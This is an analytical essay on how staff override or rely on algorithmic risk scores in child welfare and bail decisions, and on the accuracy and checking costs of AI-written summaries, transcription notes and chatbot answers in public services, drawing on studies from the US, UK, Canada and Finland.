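Modest evidence suggests that decisions improved overall after the county introduced the tool. The county still investigated about 45 percent of referrals, but the share of investigations that led to a new case rose from 18 to 21 percent, and the share that led to no services fell from 63 to 56 percent. The rest involved families who already had an open case. This is a before-and-after comparison, so other changes at the same time may explain the difference.

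### Do experienced staff override better?

Screeners who worked in the tool's first years had learned to read the records without a score. De-Arteaga and colleagues wondered whether people hired later would compensate for the tool's errors as well as these screeners did.

Cheng and Chouldechova compared 76 screeners who handled about 28,700 referrals between December 2016 and the end of 2019. Eleven were senior staff who had worked at the hotline before the tool was introduced, 16 were regular staff who joined afterwards, and the other 49 were mostly temporary. Senior staff sent more families for investigation at every score, even after the researchers accounted for the allegations, the supervisor and other details of the case. Newer staff's decisions followed the scores more closely.

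However, the researchers found no evidence that senior staff were better at compensating for the faulty scores. This is only mildly reassuring for agencies with high turnover, because the newer screeners weren't working alone. They sat close to experienced colleagues, and every report went to a supervisor. An agency where everyone had learned the job with a score on the screen might get a different result.

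We also can't tell from the study whether the senior staff's extra investigations were a good idea. They may have noticed dangers that newer colleagues missed, or investigated families who should have been left alone. Cheng and Chouldechova had no reliable record of which children had been maltreated, so they studied patterns in the decisions and made no claim about their quality.

### A trial that measured harm to children

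Hospital records are a better benchmark than a corrected score, because they show harm to children and don't depend on what the child protection agency chose to investigate. In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) used them to evaluate a randomised trial in a Colorado county, which the Allegheny County Department of Human Services identifies as Larimer County.

The trial ran for 17 months from November 2020 and covered 4,681 children. Teams of about six people met each weekday morning to decide which reports to investigate. Software randomly assigned each household to one of two groups, and teams could see the scores for only one group. A household stayed in its group if somebody reported it again.

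The tool scored each child from 1 to 20 on the chance of entering foster care within two years. It didn't recommend a decision, so teams had nothing to override. They could close a high-scoring report without asking permission. Managers encouraged staff to look at the score but didn't require it. The meeting notes show that teams looked at the score in at least 73 percent of the decisions where they could.

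Children whose scores were available went on to have 21 percent fewer hospital visits for injuries, or about 0.13 per child instead of 0.17. If the tool had no effect, chance would produce a difference at least this large about 7 percent of the time (p = 0.068). The January 2025 abstract gives the reduction as 29 percent, but the paper's detailed results give 21 percent.

Grimon and Mills also combined six kinds of hospital visit associated with maltreatment into one index, which fell by 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046). They chose the six measures before the trial but not the way to combine them, and this choice affects how convincing the result looks. A simple count of the same visits fell by 13 percent (p = 0.100), though all six measures fell. The trial is fairly good evidence that the tool made children safer, but much weaker evidence of how much.

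Measures from the agency's own files would probably have missed the benefit. The trial found no significant change in repeat reports, and it was too small to detect even a large change in removals.

### How a score can help when nobody follows it

Teams with access to the scores investigated no more families than teams without access, and no more of the high-scoring ones. At every score, the chance of an investigation was about the same whether or not the team could see the score.

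Grimon and Mills argue that the teams chose better in ways that had little to do with whether a score was high or low. Their main evidence is that, among children whose reports the teams closed, those with an available score came to less harm later (0.06 standard deviations less on the hospital index, significant only at the 10 percent level). Households with and without an available score began with about the same risk because assignment was random, and teams closed about the same share of reports in each group. The teams must therefore have sent some of the riskier children for investigation and closed reports on safer ones in their place.

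Investigators' findings fit this explanation. They found injuries on about 11 percent of the children they visited in cases where the team had access to the scores, compared with 6 percent where it didn't. The investigators themselves didn't normally know the scores.

The meeting notes give some idea of what the teams did differently when they had the scores. The share of discussions that mentioned siblings or custody rose by 4.1 percentage points, and the share that used words such as "new", "prior" or "immediate" rose by 4.3 points. The score was based largely on past involvement with child protection and contained nothing about the current report. Grimon and Mills suggest that summing up the history in a number left the team more time to think about what the caller had just said and whether it was new.

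That explanation is plausible, but word counts can't prove it. It fits the finding that the benefits appeared almost entirely in complicated cases. When the notes contained no sign of uncertainty, having the score made no measurable difference to the child.

Grimon and Mills can't rule out that any prompt to think about a family's history would have worked just as well, whatever score was shown. There is a little evidence against this. For 11 percent of the children in the group with scores, the team tried to open the score but the system failed to show it. Those children did about as well as the ones whose scores the trial had deliberately hidden.

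The researchers also estimated what would have happened if the county had investigated every family above a certain score. They concluded that this probably wouldn't have helped, because teams were already picking out high-scoring children who later came to little harm. This is the trial's most direct evidence that departing from a score can be good judgement, but it is also some of the least certain, since the tool didn't make decisions alone for any group of families in the trial.

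The trial has close ties to the tool's developers. Rhema Vaithianathan and her colleagues at the Centre for Social Data Analytics built the tool, and the trial was part of a wider research programme that she led with Emily Putnam-Hornstein. The centre also supplied the scores and the record of each household's group. The trial's two authors work at other universities, got their funding from Princeton and registered the trial in advance. The ties to the developers don't make the result wrong, but a result this important should be repeated by people with no connection to them.

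Earlier versions of the paper reported a highly significant reduction in health gaps between groups of children. That result depended on an error in how the researchers had used a statistics program, which they have openly corrected. They still estimate that the gaps narrowed, but can't distinguish the change from zero.

### Why Douglas County looks different

Fitzpatrick and co-authors ran a similar trial in Douglas County, the county whose meeting transcripts show teams keeping to their decisions when a score contradicted them. According to the Allegheny department's summary, the tool cut the time staff spent on each referral by about 5 percent, and staff relied on it less when they had better information elsewhere. But Larimer's teams didn't spend significantly less time on their discussions.

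One reason to expect different results is that the counties assigned families differently. Douglas County assigned the tool to teams by the day, so a family could get a team with the tool for one report and a team without it for the next. Suppose somebody reports a family three times, and each time there is an even chance that the team has the tool. If the first team doesn't have it, there is still a 75 percent chance that at least one of the next two will. The two groups of families therefore have similar experiences, which makes any long-term benefit to children hard to detect. Larimer avoided this by keeping each household in the same group.

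The counties also introduced the score at different points in their meetings. Douglas County's teams opened it after their discussion, when they had more or less decided. In Larimer, someone read out the allegation and somebody looked up the score before the team deliberated. If a score helps by changing what teams discuss, they need to see it before the discussion ends.

Nobody has tested this by varying, within one county, whether staff see the score before or after they decide. If it is right, agencies that make staff decide first protect their independent view but may lose the benefit of the score.

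Neither the Douglas County transcripts nor the Larimer trial showed that teams investigated more often when scores were higher. The transcripts can show whether a score reversed a decision during the discussion, but they are much less likely to show that it led someone to ask a better question about custody.

### Overrides and race in Allegheny County

Workers who override a tool can also make its effects more equal or less equal. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) compared what Allegheny County's staff did between August 2016 and May 2018 with what would have happened if the county had automatically investigated every report with a score of 15 or more.

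The researchers first calculated that the automatic rule would have sent 71 percent of Black children and 51 percent of white children for investigation, while staff using the tool sent 62 and 53 percent. In April 2022 the county told them that it used different data for its own analyses, and sent them a corrected file. They published new figures that month in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022). The last row below comes from that paper's count of children with the "mandatory" label.

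| Who decides | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |
| Staff with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |
| Tool alone, scores of 15 or more | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |
| Tool alone, "mandatory" label only | 32.5% | 20.8% | 11.7 |

The researchers chose 15 because the screen labels scores of 15 and above as high risk. On the corrected data, that rule would have sent far more families to investigation than staff did, so the comparison isn't quite fair to the tool. But a rule based on the "mandatory" label would have sent far fewer, and the gap would still have been larger than under staff decisions. The finding that staff decisions were more equal than the tool's therefore doesn't seem to depend on the cutoff.

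However, the gap in staff's decisions was about the same before the tool arrived, so they didn't make decisions much more equal. The simplest reading of the table is that staff carried on much as before and kept the tool from widening the gap.

The researchers' interviews with 13 screeners and supervisors suggest how this happened. In one case they observed, a judge had asked the county to look into the family of a child in juvenile detention. The family had used public mental health services more than 50 times, and the score was 20. The caseworker wanted to close the report because the child was already in custody, so an investigation would achieve nothing. In another case, a mother had allegedly withheld her daughter's psychiatric medicine. The tool applied its low-risk protocol, but the caseworker wanted an investigation because the allegation was serious and resembled an earlier one.

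Neither caseworker was trying to change the racial gap, but if Black families have more contact with public agencies on average, a caseworker who gives that contact less weight will close more reports about Black children. Some staff deliberately considered racial bias in who gets reported, while most described the smaller gap as a by-product of looking at the whole case. They gave these explanations in 2021, three to five years after the decisions, so they may have remembered events as more orderly than they were.

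Some of these corrections may have been based on wrong guesses about the tool. One caseworker thought that families on welfare scored higher than similar families with private insurance, but the county says that receiving public benefits was associated with a lower score for 45 percent of families.

### Did the tool or the staff narrow the gap?

The Allegheny department instead credits the tool itself with reducing racial disparities. It cites a study by Rittenhouse and co-authors, who compared the gap before and after the tool's introduction with the gap among referrals the tool didn't affect. They found that the difference in investigation rates between Black and white children with the highest scores fell from 10.6 to 1.8 percentage points. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, a GroupLens blog post about the research by Cheng and colleagues, asks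 how a tool with more unequal recommendations could have led staff to make more equal decisions.

It could, because the two sides measure different gaps. Rittenhouse and co-authors' figure compares Black and white children with similar scores, whereas the table above compares all Black children with all white children. Suppose staff investigated 60 percent of children with high scores and 30 percent of the rest, regardless of race. That would leave no gap between Black and white children with similar scores. But 68 percent of Black children and 50 percent of white children had high scores, so staff would investigate about 50 percent of Black children and 45 percent of white children overall.

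A tool can therefore lead staff to treat children with the same score more consistently and still leave an overall racial gap, because Black children have higher scores on average. Which gap matters more depends on whether the scores reflect real differences in danger. If they do, treating equal scores equally is a reasonable goal. If they partly reflect who gets reported and who uses public services, treating equal scores equally would build the unfairness in those patterns into the decisions.

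Rittenhouse and co-authors' design is better suited to measuring the tool's effects. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that their before-and-after figures can't isolate those effects, because the county introduced the tool everywhere at once while other policies were changing. De-Arteaga and colleagues studied the first 17 months and concluded that the tool had neither significantly reduced nor increased racial disparities.

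A smaller racial gap doesn't make the decisions better in every respect, since staff could shrink it by leaving children of one race in danger. The researchers tried to check accuracy by counting an investigation as correct if the child was later removed, or if somebody reported the child again within two months. In the original data, the tool alone was right more often than staff using it (51.0 against 46.5 percent), but in the corrected data, staff were right more often (50.4 against 48.4 percent). Stapleton and colleagues withdrew the original conclusion and now say they can't tell from the data which was more accurate. The comparison was unreliable even before the correction, because an investigation can itself lead to a removal.

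### Judges who override

The strongest warnings about overrides come from courts. Many American courts give judges a risk score to help them decide whether to release a defendant before trial. De-Arteaga and colleagues report that these tools were supposed to reduce jailing sharply, but that studies found a smaller reduction than hoped, or none, largely because judges varied so much in how far they followed the recommendations.

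Albright's study of bail in Kentucky found that racial gaps grew. As Cheng and Chouldechova describe it, the policy recommended the same treatment for Black and white defendants at the same risk level. The default for moderate-risk defendants was release without having to put up money, but judges overrode it more often for Black defendants than for similar white ones. Judges in whiter counties were also more willing to follow the recommendation to release low-risk defendants.

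A small difference in override rates is enough to create a racial gap in decisions. If a tool recommends release without payment for 100 Black and 100 white defendants, and judges override it for 40 of the Black defendants and 30 of the white defendants, the rates of release without payment differ by ten percentage points even though the recommendations were the same. According to Cheng and colleagues, the Kentucky judges' decisions with the tool were more unequal than both the tool's recommendations and judges' decisions before it was introduced.

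Studies such as Albright's and the one by Stevenson and Doleac typically compare defendants just above and just below a score cutoff, who should be nearly identical apart from the recommendation. This comparison measures the recommendation's effect well near the cutoff, but provides little evidence about defendants with very high or very low scores.

Grimon and Mills cite Angelova, Dobbie and Yang's research on bail as evidence of questionable overrides, but also as an example of skilled people improving on a tool by considering a defendant's mental health, addiction and finances. The research suggests that judges' discretion isn't the whole problem, since it lets them use relevant facts the tool doesn't have as well as act on hunches.

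The closest court equivalent to Allegheny's software fault comes from a study of sentencing in Maryland, where human mistakes made some recommendations wrong. According to De-Arteaga and colleagues, judges tended to discount recommendations that were mistakenly harsh, but were more likely to follow mistakenly lenient ones for violent offences. Allegheny's staff, by contrast, were better at correcting scores that were too low. People may correct the errors that bother them most and leave the rest.

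### What separates good overrides from bad ones

The best-supported explanation is that overrides improve decisions when the worker has relevant information that the tool lacks. Larimer's results improved when teams paid more attention to the new allegation and to who had custody, and the Allegheny caseworker knew that the child with a score of 20 was in detention. But no study randomly assigned which workers received this extra information, so its effect on overrides remains an inference.

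Extra information isn't always useful. A judge sees how a defendant dresses and speaks, which is information the tool lacks, and may make worse decisions because of it.

Staff could open the original records, which probably explains much of what happened during the Allegheny fault. De-Arteaga and colleagues think so, but the county never took that access away, so there is no comparison to prove it. Still, an agency that showed staff only the score to save time would remove their best protection against a fault like this one. Access to the records wouldn't help them much if a model produced a wrong score from correct data.

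Researchers have tested the effect of experience without the tool a little more directly by comparing Allegheny's senior and newer screeners, and found no advantage for senior staff in dealing with faulty scores. Experience of the work itself may still matter. Cheng and Chouldechova describe an online experiment in which members of the public made predictions about defendants with a tool's help. The participants were less accurate than the tool and couldn't judge how accurate either they or it had been. But they lacked both the training and the knowledge of context that real decision-makers have, so the experiment can't show which gap explains their results.

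Working with colleagues may be another condition for good overrides. Allegheny's reports pass through at least two people, and Larimer's teams had to agree unanimously. A colleague can ask why a worker wants to override a score before anyone acts on the decision. Cheng and colleagues suspect that working together helped limit individual bias at the hotline, but they didn't compare decisions made with and without collaboration, and colleagues can also share a prejudice.

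None of these studies tested whether staff override better when they find out what happened afterwards, though it seems obvious that they would. In most of the settings, staff would see only some of the outcomes, because their own decisions determine which ones they see. A judge who hears only about released defendants who went on to commit crimes could learn to override only towards detention, and she would feel more certain each time she did.

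## Trust in AI-written summaries, notes and answers

Staff often struggle to judge how far to trust AI-written text, because errors are hard to notice and looking for them takes time. It should still be easier than judging how far to trust a risk score, because staff can often check a summary against the file within minutes. If a summary says a child was absent from school 14 times in March, the caseworker can count the absences in the attendance record. A judge may never learn whether a risk score was right about a defendant.

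### Errors in fluent text

A wrong sentence in a summary reads as smoothly as a right one. According to Digital Trends' *UK health advocates warn AI transcription tools could put patients at risk*, one patient's scan showed "null demyelination", meaning no sign of a nerve condition linked to multiple sclerosis. The AI tool recorded that the patient had demyelination. Dropping one word reversed the finding and left a perfectly ordinary medical sentence. The case comes from Healthwatch England, which speaks for patients and also heard about confused drug names and missing instructions for repeat prescriptions. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records*, counts 27 AI scribes in use in Britain's health service, none of them regulated as a medical device. (A scribe listens to a consultation and writes the note.)

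Omissions are harder to catch because they leave nothing on the page to question. *Miało pomagać, jest zagrożeniem. AI wprowadza w błąd lekarzy*, a Polish news report from TVN24, describes how Ontario's auditor general tested 20 AI scribes on simulated consultations. Nine added false information and suggested treatment, such as blood tests, that nobody had mentioned. Twelve recorded a different drug from the one the doctor had prescribed, and 17 left out key details about the patient's mental health. These are counts of scribes, not notes, so they don't show how often a doctor would encounter an error.

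Officials replied that doctors must review every note and that nobody had reported harm to a patient, even though about 5,000 physicians in the province use AI scribes (Mondaq's *Double Checking Doctor Notes*). This is weak reassurance about omissions, because if a scribe leaves out a patient's remark about suicidal thoughts, the next doctor has no reason to suspect anything is missing.

Summarising a file also means deciding what matters in it, which is partly a professional judgement. *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (2026), a study with a large Canadian child welfare agency, tested language models on families' service plans and day-to-day case notes. The models could help trace how themes developed over a case, but they couldn't correctly identify which notes were relevant to the family's goals, especially in complex cases. A tool like this may therefore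 be least dependable on the long, complex files that staff most want help with.

The worker also signs what the tool writes. Once a social worker approves a draft note, the tool's words become her account of the visit. By contrast, a screener who sees a score of 19 records her own decision alongside it, and anyone reviewing the case can tell the two apart.

### How long a check can take

A summary saves the time it would take to read the files, minus the time spent reading and checking the summary. If a caseworker needs 60 minutes to read a family's files and 10 minutes to read the summary, the summary saves 50 minutes minus the time spent checking it.

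| How she checks the summary | Checking time | Time saved |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 0 minutes | 50 minutes |
| Main statements against the files | 20 minutes | 30 minutes |
| Reads all the files anyway | 60 minutes | −10 minutes |

A caseworker who doesn't trust the tool at all would be better off without it. One who trusts it completely saves the most time but passes on all its errors, and an agency that measured only time saved would rate her as its most successful user.

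Checking only a few statements in an AI-written summary can easily miss errors. Suppose a summary contains 40 statements, two of them wrong, and each statement takes half a minute to check. Checking all 40 takes 20 minutes and should find both errors. Checking ten at random takes five minutes but has a 56 percent chance of missing both. A worker can improve the odds by choosing statements where a small error would matter, such as drug doses, dates, who said what, and anything containing "no" or "not".

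But checking all 40 statements would not show her what the summary left out. To find omissions she has to read the files, which she could do for one case in ten, chosen at random. Her average saving would fall from 30 minutes to 26, and she would gradually learn what the tool tends to leave out and from which kinds of file.

Draft notes are harder to check than summaries because their source is a conversation. The worker can compare the note with her memory, which fades, or listen to the recording, which takes as long as the visit did. According to the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Transcribing trust*, Keir Starmer claimed as prime minister that AI tools could "almost halve" the time social workers spend on paperwork. Saving that much time would only be possible if most notes needed very little checking.

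### Summaries and policy search in asylum cases

The Home Office tested two tools on asylum casework in 2024. The first summarises transcripts of applicants' interviews, which can run to 50 pages or more. The second answers questions about conditions in applicants' home countries by searching and summarising the department's policy notes. Staff can't rely on either tool alone to decide a claim, and when they use the second they also have to open the full policy document.

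The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) compared staff who had a tool with colleagues who didn't.

| | Interview summaries | Policy search |
|---|---|---|
| When | Two eight-week phases, May to June and September to October 2024 | October to December 2024 |
| Staff with the tool | 60, then 45 | 50 |
| Staff without it | 15 in each phase | 30 |
| Cases logged, with and without the tool | 334 and 95 | 270 and 214 |
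| Average time saved per case | 23 minutes (32%) | 37 minutes |

The first saving implies that reviewing a transcript took about 72 minutes without a summary and 49 with one. But technical specialists had read every summary before caseworkers saw it, and they removed 9 percent because of errors or missing information. The 23-minute saving doesn't account for the specialists' time. If the department dropped this step, about one in 11 summaries reaching caseworkers would be one that a specialist would have removed. If caseworkers then spent an extra 23 minutes checking each case, they would save no time.

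Checking was also slow because the summaries didn't show where in the transcript each point came from. The designers had left out references to keep the pilot technically simple, and some of the staff interviewed said they had saved very little time as a result.

Even after this screening, 23 percent of users surveyed were not fully confident in the summaries, which is probably six people, since only 26 answered. Seventy-seven percent thought the summary helped them understand a case quickly, but only 42 percent felt it contained the right amount of information. The department excluded the second phase's survey because only six people replied. The survey on the policy search tool drew more replies, 39 from 50 users. Seventy-nine percent of those respondents were confident that the tool's answers matched the policy notes, though only 54 percent said they would go on using it.

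The evaluation found no sign that either tool made decisions better or worse. Assessors checked a sample of decisions from each group, and a similar share passed. The department doesn't give the sample size. The faulty summaries had also already been removed, so the result can't show what happens when a caseworker receives one.

None of the staff interviewed about the summaries thought they had influenced their decisions or could do so. This is hard to reconcile with the survey. A summary that shapes a caseworker's first understanding of a claim can affect what she later looks for in the transcript. Suppose an applicant gives the wrong date for her arrest and corrects it 30 pages later. If the summary includes only the first date, the caseworker may start to doubt the applicant's honesty before opening the transcript.

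A legal opinion makes a similar criticism. According to EIN, a British immigration law information service, the opinion stresses that both tools "create new text for the Decision-Maker to consider" and don't just index or organise the source. The Open Rights Group, a digital rights organisation, thinks this could help applicants challenge refusals in court.

The Home Office called for larger evaluations because the pilots were small, relied on staff's own reports, and took place in units it had chosen because they were available. By November 2025 all asylum decision-makers had access to the policy search tool, and the minister Alex Norris expected a full roll-out of the summaries in the new year (Parallel Parliament's *Asylum* (2025)). When asked in April 2026 how the department was monitoring early use, Norris repeated that decision-makers can't use the summary tool to decide a claim (Parallel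 Parliament's *Asylum* (2026)). His answer describes the software's limits accurately, but a caseworker short of time can still rely on a summary and read the transcript less carefully.

### Social workers and AI transcription

Social workers in Britain have taken up AI transcription quickly. CARE (2026), a Christian policy charity, reports that 85 local authorities use it in social care. The figure comes from the Ada Lovelace Institute, which interviewed 39 social workers and managers at 17 authorities in England and Scotland in 2025, according to CASCAIDr (2026), a social care advice organisation.

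Staff gave the institute mostly favourable feedback. They described less time spent on administration, better relationships with the people they worked with, and a better work-life balance (Information for Practice's *Social workers fully accountable for use of AI tools* (2026)). A social worker who isn't typing can also look at the person in front of her, a benefit not included in the time calculation.

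The institute also found that harmful inaccuracies could end up in official documents. CARE mentions false warnings of suicidal thoughts in people's records. *AI Transcription Errors in Social Work* (2026), a secondhand account with no named author, describes a case in which the client had never expressed such thoughts. In another case, a child was describing conflict between their parents, and the transcript contained stray words such as "fishfingers" and "flies". Regional accents sometimes came out as gibberish.

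Gibberish is probably less dangerous than a plausible invention, since anyone who reads "fishfingers" in the middle of an account of a family argument will know something went wrong. An invented reference to suicidal thoughts looks like a normal part of a social work record. The institute's interviews show that both kinds of error happen, but can't be used to estimate how often.

The time spent checking varied just as widely. According to the same account, some social workers spent hours, while others were too overloaded to look closely. If one worker loses 30 minutes on every note and a colleague saves 50, the average saving is ten minutes. That would look like a modest success, even though the tool slows the first worker down and the second may be filing notes that contain its mistakes.

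### Who answers for a mistake in the record

The institute's report found that social workers "assume full responsibility" for the tools, a finding reproduced in the Probation Institute's *Scribe and Prejudice*. But social workers differed greatly over how reliable the tools were and what keeping a "human in the loop" involved. Information for Practice notes that they took on this responsibility despite a lack of training and guidance.

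A worker who approves an AI-written note accepts the text as her own, so she can't use the tool's output as an excuse for an error, as she could if she had followed a bad score. In this respect, AI-written notes fit Elish's idea of the moral crumple zone better than scores do.

The British Association of Social Workers, the profession's membership body, has warned that AI errors could lead to disciplinary action against staff, and wants clear guidance on when and how to use the tools. The makers of Magic Notes, one of the most widely used products, defended it by citing its specialised features and consistent performance. (*AI Transcription Errors in Social Work* is again the source for both positions.)

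The association has the stronger argument. Employers choose the tool and decide how much time staff have to check its output. If a manager treats all 50 minutes from the earlier example as saved and fills them with another case, the caseworker no longer has the 20 minutes she needs for checking. It would be unfair to discipline her alone for an error that results. She should still answer for approving a note with a mistake she could easily have corrected, such as the wrong name for the child.

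The suppliers' reply needs supporting figures. A product can perform consistently and still mistranscribe the same accent in every meeting. A council needs to know how many errors the tool makes per note in real visits with the people its staff see. Few councils probably have that information, since the institute described current approaches to evaluation as "limited and light-touch" (Local Government Lawyer's *AI transcription tools in social work introducing new risks*). In *Scribe and prejudice?*, Parker (2026) argues on the institute's behalf for robust regulation, testing and guidance.

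Mistakes in a note can also affect people who never see the tool. A judge in a family case reads a social worker's statement as a professional's account of what a parent said. A parent who disputes the record has to contradict the social worker, who may sincerely remember the visit as the note describes it. Hilborne (2026), in *Family justice “at risk from AI transcription tools”*, reports a warning that transcription tools are already affecting the integrity of written documents and pose "significant risks" for family justice.

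### Caseworkers and a chatbot that is sometimes wrong

*LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) tested how often staff accept a wrong answer, which interviews can't show, by controlling how often a chatbot was right. The researchers recruited 125 caseworkers who help people claim benefits at non-profit organisations in Los Angeles, and gave each 45 multiple-choice questions about food stamps. The questions were based on errors that government auditors often find, and experts had confirmed the correct answers.

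The researchers randomly assigned 31 caseworkers to work alone and 94 to see a chatbot's suggestion beside every question. The researchers had selected the suggestions in advance, which let them set the chatbot's accuracy at ten levels between 53 and 100 percent. The suggestions appeared on screen as though the chatbot were typing them.

Caseworkers without chatbot suggestions got 49 percent of the questions right. Those with a poor chatbot (53 to 73 percent accurate) got 57 percent, those with a medium one (80 to 93 percent) got 73 percent, and those with a very good one (96 to 100 percent) got 76 percent. Beyond medium accuracy, a better chatbot hardly improved their answers, which Gosciak and colleagues call the "AI underreliance plateau".

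To see what individual suggestions did, they looked at 35 questions on which some caseworkers had seen a wrong one.

| Question | Right with no suggestion | Right after a correct suggestion | Right after a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 75.0% | 85.4% | 29.7% |
| Medium | 53.9% | 79.1% | 22.2% |
| Hard | 22.4% | 67.7% | 13.2% |
| All 35 | 38.0% | 72.9% | 18.5% |

Wrong suggestions did the most damage on easy questions, which most caseworkers could answer without help. (Only four of the 35 questions were easy, so those percentages are rough.)

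The last row allows an estimate of the two reliance rates. Working alone, caseworkers got 62 percent of these questions wrong. Correct suggestions reduced this to about 27 percent, so the corrected share is roughly 56 percent. Caseworkers got the other 38 percent right alone and kept about half of those right answers when given a wrong suggestion, so the held share is roughly 49 percent. A caseworker who chose at random between her own answer and the chatbot's whenever they differed would score 50 percent on both.

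This estimate compares different people, because nobody recorded a first answer before seeing the suggestion. It also assumes that correct suggestions never led anyone to abandon a right answer. But it fits the study's other results. Caseworkers' impressions of the chatbot's accuracy were almost unrelated to its actual accuracy (r = 0.04), and they agreed with a poor chatbot about as often as with a good one. Whether they followed a suggestion seemed to depend more on their general willingness to agree than on whether the suggestion was right.

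The experiment made errors unusually hard to spot because the researchers chose the most plausible wrong suggestion for each question and asked caseworkers not to look anything up. At work, caseworkers could check the policy manual, though they might not have time. In the experiment, 37 percent of participants failed an attention check.

Gosciak and colleagues think that failing to use correct answers is a much bigger problem than accepting wrong ones. A rough calculation supports them. Suppose a chatbot answers 85 of 100 questions correctly, and caseworkers would get 49 right alone. At the rates above, they would get about 19 questions wrong despite being offered the right answer, and the chatbot would mislead them on about four that they would otherwise have gotten right. The two problems would be about equally serious if misleading a client were five times as bad as failing to improve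 an answer, for instance because a family that qualifies for food stamps never applies.

The researchers believe caseworkers ignored correct suggestions because they didn't trust the chatbot. That is plausible, but more trust wouldn't necessarily have been justified. A caseworker who can't tell a perfect chatbot from one that is wrong almost half the time has good reason to be cautious. A caseworker who followed every suggestion would have done very well with the perfect chatbot, but only about as well as an unaided caseworker with the inaccurate one.

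Current systems still get many answers wrong. The chatbot that inspired the study, built by the company Nava, answered 85 percent of the multiple-choice questions correctly, but 76 percent of a sample of them when it had to use its own words. The best model on Vals AI's *Public Benefits Bench*, Claude Opus 5, scores about 77 percent on a different set of food stamp questions. A caseworker using a chatbot like these would get a wrong answer about once every four to seven questions.

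The chatbot's suggestions raised accuracy by 21 percentage points on average but saved almost no time. The typical question took 37 seconds with a suggestion and 38 without. An agency that measured only time saved would miss the gain in accuracy.

Nava also tried its chatbot in real work for 14 weeks with 61 caseworkers at six organisations. In *Evaluating a GenAI-powered assistive chatbot for caseworkers* (Chen, Esposito and colleagues), the company and its research partners report that about 65 percent of caseworkers with access used it. They sent an average of 14 prompts each, or about one a week, and use fell over time. The chatbot linked its answers to their sources so staff could check them. The low use may reflect distrust, but caseworkers may also have been able to answer most questions faster by asking a colleague.

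### A tool that stayed inaccurate

Managers can also keep trusting a tool despite evidence that it performs poorly. *Shaky Technology, Steady Momentum* (Choroszewicz and Rannisto, 2026) describes a generative AI project in Finnish public administration, which the researchers followed for almost a year and a half. The tool was meant to help benefits claims specialists find their way through scattered and constantly changing guidance. It never became accurate, precise or consistent enough, but the innovation team kept it going.

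The University of Eastern Finland's *Generative AI projects persist in public administration* identified nine justifications for continuing the project. Five were about the tool: that it would be efficient, save money, ease staff's workload and treat citizens more fairly, and that people wanted it. The other four presented speed, bold initiative and experimentation as good, and setbacks as normal. The team could therefore treat a failed test as learning and as a reason to run another. They also expected newer language models to solve the problem, but several times the new models did not.

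As the tool kept falling short, people focused less on its answers and more on how staff used it. They suggested that staff might need training or better prompts, or that the guidance documents might need a different format. These explanations can be correct, since a vague question often gets a vague answer. But they also make it hard for a claims specialist to object, because her distrust then looks like a lack of skill.

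An agency can test whether poor answers come from the way staff write prompts. It could have experts in both the benefit rules and the tool write prompts for 100 real questions, then compare their results with those of ordinary staff. If the experts get 95 good answers and staff get 70, training might help. If the experts get only 72, better prompts won't make the tool reliable, and staff are right to distrust it.

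The agency would also have to decide in advance who judges whether an answer is good enough. In Finland, the innovation team and the claims specialists disagreed about this. The team wanted freedom to experiment, while the specialists worked to strict standards and had little room for mistakes in people's benefits.

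## Training and on-screen information that show when the tool is wrong

Teaching Finland's claims specialists to write better prompts would have taught them how to operate their tool, but not which of its answers to believe. Staff need both kinds of training. At a hotline, learning to operate the tool means learning which relatives to add to a report, how to run the score and how to record an override. Learning when to believe it involves four other things:

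- What the tool predicts. A high score forecasts that a court will remove the child within two years, and is no evidence that today's allegation is true.
- What information the tool lacks, such as what the caller has just said.
- How often the tool is wrong in different kinds of case, such as families with long files and families with thin ones.
- Practice on past cases with known answers.

Agencies can easily leave staff without this knowledge. In *Sibyl* (Zytek, Liu and colleagues, 2021), screeners in Larimer County tried out the county's risk tool, and one team said it didn't know "enough of what the score means to know how to accurately use it". Douglas County ran a three-hour training session, but not everyone read the materials.

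Telling people how accurate a tool is may not affect their trust for long. *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars* (Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag, 2021) cites a study in which a model's stated accuracy influenced people's trust, but the effect faded quickly once they saw the model in use. Practice is therefore probably the most important of the four.

### Letting people see the tool fail

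Warning people that a tool can fail seems to have much less effect than letting them see it fail. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey tested this in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008) with engineering students who supervised a simulated spacecraft's life support system. An automated aid raised an alarm when something broke, diagnosed the fault and suggested a repair. The students could check its diagnosis against the system's readings.

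The researchers warned all the students that the aid could fail and told them to check it. For half of the students, the aid also failed to raise the alarm for two of the ten faults in training. Later, during 100 minutes of work, it missed two faults and then gave a wrong diagnosis.

| Mistake | Students who had only been warned | Students who had also seen missed alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Overlooked the first fault the aid missed | 80% | 18% |
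| Overlooked the second fault the aid missed | 22% | 18% |
| Accepted the wrong diagnosis | About 74% | About 74% |

The students who had only been warned caught up as soon as the aid had failed once. People can learn this lesson safely in a simulator, but a child could be injured if they learn it while working at a hotline.

But seeing missed alarms didn't protect students from the wrong diagnosis. In an earlier experiment by Manzey, Bahner and Hüper, students who had seen wrong diagnoses in training checked later diagnoses more thoroughly, but didn't monitor the system any more closely when the aid gave no alarm. Bahner and colleagues conclude that training should include failures of every function. A screener who had practised only on scores that were too high might learn to question high scores but still trust low ones.

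The analysis included only 23 students. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, in *Misuse of automation*, used a similar simulation with 88 students and warned all of them to check every diagnosis. The aid gave half of them a wrong diagnosis at the start. When it gave a wrong diagnosis at the end, 2 of those 44 students accepted it, compared with 9 of the 44 who had never seen it fail.

Eleven students accepted the final wrong diagnosis, and six hadn't looked at every reading they needed. The other five had, but four of those seemed not to have taken in what they saw. Telling staff to open the file therefore isn't enough to ensure they really check the output. A trainer could ask staff to write down which fact in the file supports the output and which counts against it.

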